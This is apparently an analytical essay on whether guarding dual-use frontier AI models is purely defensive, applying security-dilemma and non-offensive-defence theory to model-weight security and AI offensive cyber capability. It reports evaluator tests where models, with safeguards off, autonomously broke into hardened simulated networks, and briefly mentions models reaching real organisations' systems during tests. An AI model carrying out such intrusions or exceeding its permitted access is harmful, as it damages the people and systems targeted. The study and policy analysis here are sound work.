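# Whether protecting a dual-use AI model can be a purely defensive posture

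## What it means to guard an AI model, and why some say it is not purely defensive

A frontier AI model, meaning one at or near the best of its time, costs a great deal to make and very little to copy. Developers and governments therefore guard such models, which means trying to stop others from copying, altering or disabling them. They describe this as defence. Critics say that is at most half true, because the model is itself a source of military and economic power. In this section, the *holder* is the developer that has the model, together with the state it answers to, and the *rival* is a state that lacks the model and fears what the holder could do with it. The dispute is about whether the holder can guard the model without giving the rival more to fear.

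### What a thief gets

A language model is, physically, a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers until the network that uses them writes, codes or plans well. The finished numbers, called the *model weights*, hold the model's abilities. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) explained why developers should protect this file ahead of anything else they own. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of processor-years by one estimate and a reported $78 million; Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the finished weights can skip that training. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent for roughly 750 words of output, and knowledge of the architecture (the layout of the network). Many engineers know the architecture, and a thief might be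 able to work it out from the weights.

A thief who copies a model gets nearly everything, but not the developer's staff, training methods or next model. A state that wants to run thousands of copies at once still needs data centres.

Stealing a model's weights is worse than other kinds of misuse because nobody can undo it. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, learned that a few contractors at outside vendors had obtained a key to its systems and were using models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among its most capable, running without the filters that block dangerous biology. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company contained that model within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took any weights. If someone had taken them, Anthropic could not have ended the access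 by cancelling a key. The filters would not have helped either, because a thief who runs the model on other machines can leave them out.

Frontier models are also *dual-use*, meaning that the same abilities serve civilian purposes and military or other hostile ones. A model that is good at analysing data and writing software is also good at analysing intelligence and writing weapons software. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, a group that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, reported that general-purpose models were steadily improving at simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks.

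### From RAND's five levels to the SL5 standard

RAND sorted defences for AI models into five levels by the attacker they should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. Level 4 should hold against most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 against the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5. It considered only theft, not tampering with models or disabling them.

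*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) builds on the top security level and broadens it. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the big developers. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. It covers models above an ability threshold that each developer sets, the research and software that would let someone else build a comparable model, the inputs (through which an attacker could poison a model) and the outputs (from which an attacker could train an imitation). The draft sets three aims for all of these.

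*Confidentiality* means preventing the weights from being copied. The most concrete measure is a hardware cap on how much data can leave the room where they are stored. Weights run to terabytes, far more than most answers. The draft sets no figure, but at one megabit per second, for example, a two-terabyte file would take about six months to get out, even if nobody noticed the theft. As Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, the cap works only while the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the room.

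*Integrity* means that no one has tampered with the model. An attacker who can alter a model might leave a backdoor in it, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. The draft requires the chips that host the model to run only programs with a valid cryptographic signature. This requirement does not protect against poisoned training data, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best screening now available would not stop a sophisticated adversary from poisoning it.

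*Availability* means preventing anyone from disabling the model. The draft asks developers to buy critical parts from more than one supplier where they can, so that work can continue if they lose one. This gives limited protection. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report by the firm Gladstone AI that describes attacks able to paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000, which a second chip supplier would not prevent. Availability can also conflict with the other aims. For example, at RAND's level 5, engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault.

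Lawmakers have begun to write more than one of these aims into law. An Illinois statute will require large developers to protect weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027 (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). Anthropic (2026) likewise proposed a federal framework that lists both theft and malicious modification of weights. The distinction between theft and tampering also matters to the objection that protection is not purely defensive, because a rival loses something different when it can't copy a model than when it can't sabotage one.

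Current practice falls well short of the standard. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic had put state attackers with novel methods outside the scope of its safeguards and said that no frontier developer did better. No developer can yet keep a model safe from theft by a top-tier state, and the objection concerns what happens if one succeeds.

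### The security dilemma

The objection draws on an older idea in the study of international politics, the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe, even if neither wants a fight. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the classic account. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only criminals, but states can seldom protect themselves without alarming other states. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever Britain intended.

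Jervis argues that the dilemma's severity depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. A rough test is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on attack. If it must spend well over a dollar, both sides will tend to build for attack, and both will have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

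The other variable is whether observers can tell attack from defence, that is, whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also equip it to attack. If they do not, a state can make itself safer without making others less safe. The two variables combine to give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but both sides may still find enough safety |
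| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get warning | Doubly stable |

The security measures around an AI model may one day belong in the bottom right-hand corner, where defence has the advantage and can be told apart from offence. A cap on outgoing data looks nothing like a weapon, and if the SL5 programme works, defenders will have the advantage over thieves. But both variables also apply to the model being protected. Even if a secure data centre settled who has the weights, attack may well have the upper hand in the contests where the holder might use them, and a model that finds software flaws looks the same whether its owner means to patch them or exploit them.

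Jervis saw the same difficulty with forts. He defined a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out of one's territory but cannot enter the enemy's, and a fort is the obvious example. But protection can also help an aggressor, as when a criminal wears a bulletproof vest. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that the countries of Central Europe would begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and they saw that France could not get in. The forts threatened nobody themselves, but they freed the rest of the German army to do so. Jervis concluded that "purely defensive postures are rarely possible", because armies and mobile guns usually stand behind the walls.

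### The objection in four steps

A *posture* is the whole of a side's forces, plans and deployments, as opposed to any single weapon or measure. With that word in hand, the case against calling the guarding of a frontier model purely defensive runs as follows:

1. A posture is purely defensive only if it adds nothing to what a rival has to fear.
2. A frontier model is an instrument of military and economic advantage.
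3. Guarding keeps that advantage exclusive to the holder and ready for use.
4. So guarding a frontier model is not purely defensive.

Much of the support for premise 2 comes from people who want stronger guarding. Arnold argues that if China reached advanced general AI first, it could gain military and economic superiority and with it a "strategic monopoly on global power". A reader in Beijing could make the same argument about the United States. Richards and Arrington (2026) observe in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that governments no longer see advanced AI as mere commercial software. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the security of the laboratories as a national security responsibility. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked leaders from industry, government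 and civil society what mattered most in the field. The top answer was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI.

All this shows that people on the holder's side believe premise 2, but not that the premise is true of a model that never leaves its building. So the first thing to check is whether the holder can use a guarded model against a rival without moving it.

The argument depends mostly on Premise 3, which makes two claims. The first is that the advantage comes from training the model, not from guarding it. The second is that guarding adds to a rival's fears only to the extent that the rival could otherwise have done something about the advantage. The rival might have stolen the model and caught up, so the second check covers what it loses when theft fails. It might also have damaged the model, or at least looked inside to learn what it was facing. The third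 check covers the loss of those options, which bears on the words "ready for use".

Premise 1 is the easiest to attack. Read literally, it implies that even a bulletproof vest isn't purely defensive, since the wearer is a little harder to deter. Military thinkers of the late Cold War used a looser standard, *non-offensive defence*, under which a state keeps enough force to repel an attack but too little to launch one. Because Premise 1 also refers to what a rival "has to fear", the fourth check examines China's response to closely guarded American models in 2026. It is hard to separate alarm at the guarding from alarm at the models themselves in that response.

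### Three senses of "defensive"

People on the two sides of this argument often use "defensive" to mean different things. A measure is defensive *in intent* if its holder wants only to keep thieves out. It is defensive *in itself* if it cannot harm anyone, like the cap on outgoing data. It is defensive *in its effect on the rival* if it leaves the rival no worse off than before. A measure can easily be defensive in one sense but not another. Britain's navy may have been defensive in intent, but it was capable of harm. The German forts of 1936 were defensive in themselves, but not in intent or in their effect on Germany's rivals.

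Developers who call their security work defensive are usually right about the measures and may well be right about the intent. The objection is about the effect, which a rival has good reason to care about most. A rival cannot see intentions and, as Jervis pointed out, a government with peaceful intentions cannot bind its successors to them.

Harm to a rival is not enough to make a measure offensive, however. Bars on a window leave a burglar worse off, and nobody thinks that counts against the bars. If every loss to a rival made a measure offensive, no lock would count as defensive, and the most predatory rival would have the most grievances. Critics who say guarding a model is not purely defensive therefore have to identify a loss that even a state with no hostile intentions toward the model's holder would have reason to mind.

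## What non-offensive defence asks of a military posture

A usable standard for defensive postures has to specify whose losses count. Peace researchers and a few soldiers worked on that problem for armies in the 1970s and 1980s and proposed non-offensive defence. It lets a state make itself as hard to conquer as it likes, provided it does not keep the means to conquer anyone else, though no state has ever met this standard perfectly.

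### Common security

Most advocates of the doctrine based it on the political idea of *common security*. The term entered public debate through a report that an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme adopted on 25 April 1982. The commission wrote, "States can no longer seek security at each other's expense." *Policies for Common Security* (1985), a conference volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that a country cannot make itself secure for long by deciding alone how to deploy its forces, because its security also depends on how its adversaries respond. A later reference article, *Common Security* (2007), lists the six principles in the commission's report, including that all nations have a legitimate right to security and that nobody can attain it through military superiority.

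*Non-Offensive Defence in the Middle East?* (Møller, Däniker and colleagues, 1998), a book for the United Nations, debates the military side of this idea. Bjørn Møller, a Danish peace researcher, made the case for non-offensive defence; several of his co-authors thought it unworkable. For Møller, common security means allowing for an adversary's security concerns only when they are legitimate. If a state acquires strictly defensive arms, its neighbour has no need to arm in reply unless it was planning an attack that those arms would frustrate, so arming anyway reveals its intent. But a peaceful neighbour can legitimately object to new tank divisions, because they could be used to attack it.

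None of this requires goodwill, because even a selfish state, if it thinks ahead, will count its adversary's response as a drawback of its own weapons.

### Afheldt's principles and Møller's definitions

Horst Afheldt, the West German author with the best claim to have invented the doctrine, published his first proposal in 1976, before the Palme report. He started from nuclear deterrence theory, where the danger is that one side in a crisis decides it had better strike first. He wanted conventional forces that would give the other side neither a motive nor an opportunity to do so, so they should pose no threat and offer no valuable target. To avoid presenting one, he proposed spreading very small units evenly over the whole country, so that there would be little worth hitting, even with nuclear weapons.

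Later authors tried to define the doctrine. The best-known definition, by Frank Barnaby and Egbert Boeker, covers everything from weapons and logistics to war games and the textbooks in military academies. Together, these should make a country capable of credible defence without nuclear weapons, and incapable of offence. Møller defined the doctrine in absolute terms as having sufficient defensive capabilities and no offensive ones, and in relative terms as strengthening defence while weakening offence.

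The relative version is more useful, because real armies differ by degree. It requires both a stronger defence and a weaker offence, and a state can easily achieve one without the other. Germany's western fortifications of 1936, for example, strengthened its defence without weakening its offence.

### Why Møller judged postures and never single weapons

An obvious way to apply the doctrine would be to ban offensive weapons. In *Transarmament*, Galtung (1984) proposed identifying them by their physical properties. Under this test, a weapon is defensive if its range and area of destruction are so limited that its owner can essentially use it only at home, and all other weapons are offensive. The test is attractive because an inspector could apply it by measuring distances on a map.

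Møller thought it a mistake to sort weapons at all. He noted that Galtung himself admitted to grey areas and agreed that everything depended on the total system, and yet kept the definition. Tanks can be very valuable to a defender, and the most tank-heavy country in Europe was Switzerland. Attackers, for their part, can't do without anti-tank weapons. In 1974 the US Army scored the main types of weapon for their value in attack and in defence, and every type had a substantial use in both:

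| Weapon, from most to least suited to attack | Attack score divided by defence score | Score in attack | Score in defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured personnel carriers | 2.17 | 13 | 6 |
| Tanks | 1.16 | 64 | 55 |
| Artillery | 0.85 | 72 | 85 |
| Mortars | 0.79 | 37 | 47 |
| Armed helicopters | 0.75 | 33 | 44 |
| Anti-tank weapons | 0.59 | 27 | 46 |

Sorting weapons into offensive and defensive also tempts governments to classify them in their own favour. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments proposed to ban "offensive weapons" and tended to apply that label to the weapons their opponents had more of.

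Lynn-Jones (2001) lists, in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, the standard criticisms of the school to which Jervis belongs, including that weapons can't be classified as offensive or defensive. This doesn't undermine Møller's approach, because he agrees and classifies whole postures instead. An observer should look at the mix of units, how far they can operate from home, and what they practise. How much range matters depends on geography. Israel's frontier lies less than 50 km from its main population centres, while Russia has roughly 1,000 km to spare, so a range that hardly matters to Russia could be alarming in the Middle East.

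Møller also needed a rule for counter-attacks, since no army can defend a country by standing still, and he set the limit at the international border. Defenders may counter-attack as hard as they like on their own soil, drive the invader out, and perhaps pursue him a short way across the border. They should not be able to march on his capital, even in a war he started, because a neighbour cannot tell an army that can counter-invade from one that can invade.

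By this reasoning nobody can certify a fortress as defensive by inspecting its walls, and the same goes for a data centre.

### Mutual defensive superiority

For two adversaries, A and B, Møller reduced the doctrine to a pair of conditions:

- A's defence must exceed B's offence.
- B's defence must exceed A's offence.

He called this *mutual defensive superiority*. It differs from a balance of power, in which the two sides have equal forces. Equal forces can be very dangerous if whoever attacks first will win.

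Suppose, using invented numbers, that two sides each have a defence of 60 and an offence of 70. Both conditions fail, since either side could overrun the other, and in a crisis both have a reason to move first. If each side then shifts 20 points from offence to defence, each has a defence of 80 against an offence of 50, and both conditions hold. Neither side has become weaker overall. Any shift of more than 5 points would have been enough, because if each side moves *x* points, 60 + *x* must be greater than 70 − *x*.

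| | A's defence and offence | B's defence and offence | Is A safe? | Is B safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 and 70 | 60 and 70 | No | No |
| Both shift 20 | 80 and 50 | 80 and 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Only A shifts 20 | 80 and 50 | 60 and 70 | Yes | Yes |
| A adds 20 to defence and keeps its offence | 80 and 70 | 60 and 70 | Yes | No |

In the third row, only A has restructured, yet both sides are safe. A's new defence of 80 stops B's offence of 70, and A's reduced offence of 50 can no longer break B's defence of 60. This is why many advocates urged governments to restructure without waiting for a treaty.

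In the last row, A has spent money only on defence and can truthfully say so. But B is as exposed to attack as it was before, and it has lost the ability to hit back. Even if B had no wish to attack anyone, it could fairly object to the combination of A's stronger defence with an offence that A did not reduce.

### The spider and its web

The arithmetic does not show how a real army could lower its offensive strength without losing defensive strength. Of the many designs for doing so, the most elaborate came from the Study Group on Alternative Security Policy, a West German group of soldiers, politicians and scientists. *The spiderweb defense* (Grin and Unterseher, 1988) compared the design's mobile forces to spiders, which would trap an invader in a web of troops and barriers.

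On land, the plan in *The spiderweb defense* combined static light infantry with armoured formations, and added troops to protect the rear. Conetta (1995) explained in *Nonoffensive Defense and the Transformation of US Defense Posture* that the web covers the whole country. It includes sensors, communication lines, supply depots and prepared positions, along with lightly armed units that locate an invader and slow him down. The spiders are tanks and mechanised infantry, which destroy the invader or drive him out and rescue web units in trouble.

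The mobile units (the "spiders") are formidable inside the defensive network (the "web") because the network finds their targets, covers their movements and keeps them supplied. The design therefore needs relatively few of them. Beyond the border, without this support, their offensive strength drops sharply. A neighbour can see that they depend on a network that can't cross the border with them.

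Møller also described simpler designs. One concentrates the defence in strongholds around the capital and other vital areas. Another leaves a gap in an otherwise complete army, for example by giving up equipment for crossing rivers. A third pulls tanks back from the border and leaves anti-tank infantry there, so that any tank entering the zone gives warning of an attack. Møller cautioned that in a crisis the defender might need to bring the tanks forward, which could look like preparation for an invasion.

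### What the doctrine assumes about war on land

All these designs depend on facts about fighting for territory. Advocates did not always state these facts, because they had West Germany in mind and could take most of them for granted.

Defenders have advantages at home that they cannot take abroad. The Prussian theorist Clausewitz called defence the stronger form of combat. A common rule of thumb is that a prepared defender can stop a breakthrough with a third of the attacker's strength, although this applies to single engagements, not whole wars, and may fail if the defender is surprised. The defender has short supply lines and can scatter depots and build barriers years in advance. Its troops train where they will fight, among people who support them. Investing in these advantages greatly strengthens a country's defence while adding almost nothing to its ability to attack.

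Armies also lose power with distance. To attack far from home, an army needs transport, fuel, mobile air defence and armour to protect it while it moves. An army without these can still be strong at home. Making the spider depend on its web is a deliberate way to weaken it beyond the border.

Tanks need air cover, infantry, fuel and bridging equipment to carry out an invasion, so a state can make itself unable to invade by giving up one or two of these capabilities. According to Møller, the capabilities that only an attacker needs are also among the most expensive, and the money saved would buy many anti-tank and air-defence weapons. If he is right, the example above is too pessimistic, because giving up 20 points of offence would pay for more than 20 points of defence.

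Neighbours can see a change to a non-offensive posture, and no government can reverse it quickly. Møller called military postures "frozen strategies", since they show how a state planned to fight when it chose its equipment. Observers can count tanks by satellite and watch exercises. An army that never practises breakthroughs will almost certainly fail if it tries to improvise one. If a government changes its mind, it needs years to rebuild what it gave up, and its neighbours can use those years to respond.

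Finally, the doctrine assumes that attacking means taking ground. Møller would even call a border defence with long-range aircraft and missiles non-offensive, as long as no mobile ground forces stood ready to take and hold territory. This assumption has aged worst. Gustav Däniker, a retired Swiss major general who wrote a critical chapter in the same book, predicted that precision weapons would dissolve the front line and blur the distinction between offence and defence. He called information technology "not inherently offensive", and much of it was dual-use and on open sale, but it let its owner strike vital targets precisely. A country could suffer strategic damage without losing any land, and the doctrine has no good way to account for such damage.

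### Gorbachev's cuts of 1988

The doctrine became influential when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took it up. In December 1988 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its forces in Europe and restructure the rest for defence. It is hard to say how much of this came from the West German designs. The American political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that the designs had influenced Andrei Kokoshin, an adviser close to Gorbachev. Lutz Unterseher, who chaired the study group, recalled that a Soviet diplomat regularly collected its papers from January 1987, but he was describing his own influence. The Soviet Union also had pressing economic reasons to spend less on its army.

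The announcement tested the claim about visible change. Däniker recalls that Swiss officers suspected a deception because they had seen too much Soviet camouflage to trust a speech. Western governments were eventually persuaded, in Møller's account because the forces and exercises matched the stated doctrine. The negotiators of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe had a mandate to prioritise limiting capabilities for "surprise attack and large-scale offensive action", which is close to the doctrine's own language. The Eastern bloc collapsed at about the same time, so nobody learned whether the new arrangement would have held in a serious crisis.

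### The nuclear exception

Nuclear weapons break nearly every rule above. They reach very far and destroy vast areas, and their purpose is to threaten punishment, which Møller rejected as an aim of conventional war. Yet he and many other advocates accepted stable mutual nuclear deterrence. Neither side could hope to win a nuclear war, so each was safest if both kept small arsenals and neither threatened the other's retaliatory forces.

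Some in the movement were uncomfortable with this. According to *Common Security*, the Palme report said that common security "must replace the present expedient of deterrence". Møller answered that nobody can uninvent the bomb. He thought that knowing how to build one might be enough to deter an enemy, even without any finished weapons, but he conceded that there was no evidence either way.

The exception shows that advocates could accept a terrible weapon if it made neither side want to strike first. But they were describing two sides that both had the weapon, so a state that faces one without having its own can't take reassurance from their argument.

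### Does it invite aggression?

Most military critics complained that the doctrine was too soft. Ioannis Stivachtis, another contributor to the UN volume, argued that a state without offensive options has fewer threats to deter an enemy with, and so might attract a determined aggressor. It also cannot counter long-range attack. Däniker objected that such a state would have to accept all the damage of a war on its own territory. He wanted an army to be "hard-hitting, dangerous, incalculable". He cited Finland's defence against the Red Army in the Winter War as a warning. He admired that defence and called it a kind of non-offensive defence, but the Finns still lost considerable territory, in his view because they lacked the forces to counter-attack.

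Part of this criticism is wrong, because Møller's defenders do counter-attack, and the spiders' job is to drive invaders out. An aggressor who expects to lose his army in the web has good reason not to attack, even if nobody threatens his cities. Policy makers raised the same doubt with Grin and Unterseher, who responded by setting out the plan in enough detail for soldiers to judge it. Evaluators in Amsterdam, Bonn and Vienna found the design workable in the 1980s, though only on paper, and the Amsterdam evaluator was Boeker, himself an advocate.

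The two sides were also closer than they sounded. Däniker conceded that Swiss strategy in the Cold War matched Møller's definition to some extent, but he would not give up the ability to operate across the border "up to a certain depth". Møller allowed hot pursuit, so on land they disagreed mainly about how far across the border an army should be able to go. Under Møller's stricter limit, a state that loses a province may be unable to retake it, but its neighbours can tell that it isn't planning an invasion.

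The critics have the better case on long-range attack. Møller's remedies were nuclear deterrence in the background and help from other states, through alliances or through *collective security*, in which all members promise to assist any member that is attacked. But states cannot defend each other with forces that can operate only on their own territory, which Møller admitted was a real dilemma. He suggested that countries could each contribute one part of an offensive force, such as transport or bombers, so that they could attack only together.

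### A state with global reach

The dilemma is sharpest for a superpower like the United States, where the leading American AI models are held. In 1995 Conetta asked whether the doctrine could fit the United States. His first answer was no, because a global power has to be able to send armed forces across borders, which the doctrine exists to prevent. Taken literally, the doctrine would require the United States to give up most of its long-distance forces and shrink its military to less than a third of its Cold War size.

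Conetta then had second thoughts, because America's allies had built their own forces on the assumption that it would help them, and a sudden withdrawal would upset the balance in several regions at once. Superpowers also restrain their friends, and he thought the decline of Soviet influence in the Persian Gulf had probably contributed to Iraq's decision to invade Kuwait in 1990.

His solution was to separate reach from offensive strength. Some of the web's lighter units could fly to a threatened country and join the web there. They would be of little use without the host's depots, sensors and tanks, so they could not come uninvited. The full change would have to wait until other states had restructured too, because light units can only join a web that already exists. In the meantime, he wanted American planners to separate the defensive phase of any intervention from the counter-offensive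 with a pause for diplomacy, and to rely less on bombing industrial targets and political leaders deep inside a country.

Differences in size remain a problem even if every state cooperates. Suppose the state with 60 points of defence and 70 of offence has a neighbour five times as strong, with 300 and 350. If the neighbour shifts the same share of its strength to defence as before, it ends up with 400 and 250. The small state would reach only 130 even if it turned all its strength into defence. It would not be safe until the neighbour cut its offence below 130, a fifth of the neighbour's total strength. Conetta's own example was Estonia, which no restructuring could protect from a determined Russian attack.

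A similar problem arises when there are more than two states. If three states each have a defence of 80 and an offence of 50, each is safe from either of the others alone, but any two can combine their offence to attack the third with 100. To be safe from any pair, each state would need to shift further towards defence, to about 87 and 43. Conetta concluded that restructuring needs outside support from alliances, collective security or a standing international force. He preferred the international force, but acknowledged that by some estimates it would need several hundred thousand people.

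## First check: can the guarded model be used against a rival from where it sits?

Møller would allow a force that is strong at home and cannot cross the border. A guarded model resembles such a force in that it never leaves its data centre, but the text it sends and receives crosses borders easily. If the holder can use the model to break into a rival's computers, the rival has reason to fear it however safe the weights are. Researchers have tested hacking more directly than any other form of attack.

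### The Zero Energy tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs some tests on simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. It gives a model an objective and leaves it to plan and carry out the attack alone. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small and weakly defended company. AISI concluded that the model could attack such networks by itself once it had access. It did not claim more because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

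AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for the model to find. The network belongs to an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. As Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, it has three separate systems of user accounts, for general business, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and the machines run protective software. The model starts on an attacker's computer that can reach the network but has no login. It has to recover the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research system, which would give it control of the Windows machines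 there. AISI gave the models no other information.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while an older one, released in July, never succeeded.

| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
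| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attacks. The models did original research to get in, forming hypotheses about the hardened services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI had not seen on any earlier range.

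Several conditions favoured the attacker:

- AISI switched off the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to the intrusion.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as internal ones. They could reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines that face outwards.
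- AISI had turned off some Windows protections that worked badly in a simulation, including one for login secrets.
- The machines had only the security updates issued before September 2026.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this gives an attacker fewer ways in as well as less to navigate.

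The absence of safeguards from the tests matters a great deal to a company worried about criminals using the public version of a model, but a rival state can take no comfort from it, because the holder can switch safeguards off whenever it likes. The absence of a security team is a more serious gap in the evidence, since a rival's defence ministry probably has people on watch, and 15 hours might give them time to notice an intruder and cut it off. Because of the router mistake, the tests also show more about how well the models move through a network than how well they get into one.

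The models were also limited by having no internet access or human help. AISI noted that better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could all improve the results, and a state hacking agency could supply all three. AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", and NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress changes the risks for every organisation.

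GPT-6 Astra still could not break some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, Elite.

The most direct evidence that a model can reach outside systems comes from accidents. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real organisations' systems during security tests, as Martin (2026) recounts in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. They mostly used basic methods, such as trying exposed passwords. The targets were easy, but the models reached them without anyone moving the models' weights.

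### What the NSA reportedly does with Mythos

Whether a rival should expect such attacks depends on how the holder's government uses its models. In the United States, the most relevant agency is the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and carries out cyberattacks on foreign adversaries. In June 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to help the NSA use Mythos.

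Accounts of that report differ on whether the NSA is using Mythos offensively. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, put offensive use in the headline. Сизов (2026), in a Ukrainian summary titled *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, wrote that it was unclear whether the agency was actively using either the model or the engineers in hacking operations. In August, Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* on the Russian site SecurityLab, wrote that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on networks in Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. This would be the clearest case of a holder using a guarded model against its rivals, but a single news item is weak evidence for a claim about secret operations.

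Mythos has also reportedly been used defensively, to make American networks safer. An unnamed American official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had run it against their own classified systems and that it had found flaws within hours. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that the official did not say the model had exploited the flaws. A foreign intelligence chief who read the story would still conclude that his own networks probably had flaws that Mythos could find just as fast.

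Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, and a federal ban on Anthropic's technology followed. In April, the news site Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos anyway. A developer can try to hold back some military uses, but a rival can't rely on such a refusal. It has to plan for what the developer and the state might do together, and the state evidently wanted more than the developer would allow.

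Premise 2 of the objection also includes economic advantage, which gives a rival weaker grounds for fear. A richer neighbour may be a better customer, and a rival can often buy the products that a model helped to make. Wealth usually takes years to turn into military strength, and others can see it happening. If getting richer counted as offensive, no growing economy could have a defensive posture. The exception, which worries Arnold, would be a lead so large and sudden that a rival had no time to respond. Even then, the rival would have most to fear from the weapons bought with the new wealth.

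### Facts about land that do not hold for a model

The designs for non-offensive defence relied on several facts about fighting over territory, and a model upsets most of them.

Unlike an army, which gets weaker as it moves away from its depots, a model can attack a network on another continent as strongly as one next door, because only its commands have to travel. The measures that keep the weights in do little to stop those commands. For example, capping outgoing data at one megabit per second could delay a theft of the weights for months. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. At roughly four bytes each, that is about 290 megabytes, which could pass through the cap in about 40 minutes. The attack took 15.4 hours, so the capped connection could carry more than 20 such attacks at once. A real operation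 might also have to send large files, but the connection has plenty of spare capacity.

A rival can still put a computer out of reach by disconnecting it from every outside network. That works for a missile silo, but not for a bank or a power company that has to deal with customers.

Defenders keep some of their advantage on their own networks, where they can read the settings, try attacks on a copy and fix the flaws they find. For two weeks, AISI staff used a range of frontier models to search a test version of AISI's research platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. An outsider would have had to find the same flaw without the owner's view of the system.

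But defenders find this advantage hard to use. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that AI currently helps attackers more, for reasons that have little to do with how clever the models are. Martin reports that Chismon borrowed a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers have technical problems to solve while defenders have political ones. An attacker's program gets immediate feedback on whether a break-in has worked, which suits automated tools, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender rarely gets such a clear signal and has to work on live systems, where a bad update can cause the breakdown it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each step and answer for it.

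Some of this may be temporary. The NCSC is developing Cyber Shield, a system in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon concedes that nobody yet knows how to make such agents safe enough to act without supervision.

The old designs also assumed that a state could give up its equipment for attack and keep its equipment for defence, as an army can do without bridging gear and still have its anti-tank weapons. It is hard to think of anything a holder could remove from a model that would prevent its use for attack but preserve its use for defence. The mistake that AISI found in its cloud would have been just as valuable to an intruder, and a model could have described it to AISI and the intruder in the same words, with the only difference being what each did with the answer.

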